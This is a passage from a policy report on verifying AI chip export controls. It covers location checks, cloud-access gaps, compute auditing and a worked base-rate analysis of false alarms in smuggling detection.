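An owner might still mail in a replica or put a missing chip's serial number on another chip. This may be why mail-in inspections failed CSET's security criterion. Having the mailed chip sign a challenge would prevent both, as long as its key was still secret.

#### Who is using the chip

Location checks also miss remote access through cloud companies, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls "a path of least resistance" for organisations that can't buy the chips. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimates exclude this use, which was generally legal then. The November rules later restricted some of it.

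A similar gap exists inside the United States. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, Chinese companies operating there can buy the same chips without an export licence. A location check would not flag those chips because they would be in a permitted country.

Finding out who uses a chip requires different records. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing each cloud customer receives, using billing records and logs. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. For example, 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, perform about $10^{24}$ operations in 30 days at 40% utilisation. A customer could hide a large project by splitting it among several cloud companies, so the companies would also have to share information.

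### When most alarms are false

Even among chips that reply, most alarms could be false if few chips have been diverted. As a made-up example, suppose a system checks 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled to a forbidden country. If it flags 90% of the smuggled chips and 5% of the rest, it will raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones.

| | Smuggled | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
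| Chips checked | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged chips (15%) are smuggled. The check wrongly flags a small share of legitimate chips, but legitimate chips outnumber smuggled ones 99 to 1.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common smuggling is among the chips checked. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips were smuggled, the same check would flag 9,000 smuggled chips and 4,500 others, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Epoch AI's median equals roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and if 3% of the chips in the example were smuggled, 36% of the alarms would be real. The share will be higher if BIS starts with countries and sellers it already has reason to suspect.

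Repeating the check seems an obvious way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the system flags a chip only if it fails every time. If each failure is independent of the others, as when random congestion delays a reply, the false alarms almost disappear. But some causes don't go away. Suppose instead that 4,000 of the honest chips always fail because their traffic takes a long detour, and each of the other 95,000 has a 1% chance of failing any given check. Suppose also that 900 of the smuggled chips always fail, while the other 100 always pass because their owners have copied the keys. The first check gives the same results as before, but the later ones don't:

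| Failures needed to flag a chip | Independent errors: smuggled chips flagged | Independent errors: honest chips flagged | Lasting causes: smuggled chips flagged | Lasting causes: honest chips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4,950 | 900 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 810 | 248 | 900 | 4,010 |
| 3 | 729 | 12 | 900 | 4,000 |

If errors are independent from one check to the next, 98% of the chips that fail three times are smuggled. If errors have lasting causes, such as Internet traffic taking a detour, only 18% are, and a hundred more checks would make almost no difference. Real errors would be a mixture of the two, but detours are common enough that the 98% figure is much too optimistic.

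False alarms also take up investigators' time. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology, so it couldn't investigate 4,000 chips one by one. The number of suspicious sites is a better measure of the workload, since one visit can clear every chip in a data centre.

How much a false alarm harms an honest owner depends on what happens next. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text says that it doesn't require kill switches or *geofencing* (restricting a chip according to its location). An honest owner's chip could therefore keep running while someone investigated. If chips shut themselves down after three failed checks, the lasting detours in this example would disable 4,000 of honest owners' chips, while the 100 smuggled chips with copied keys would keep working.
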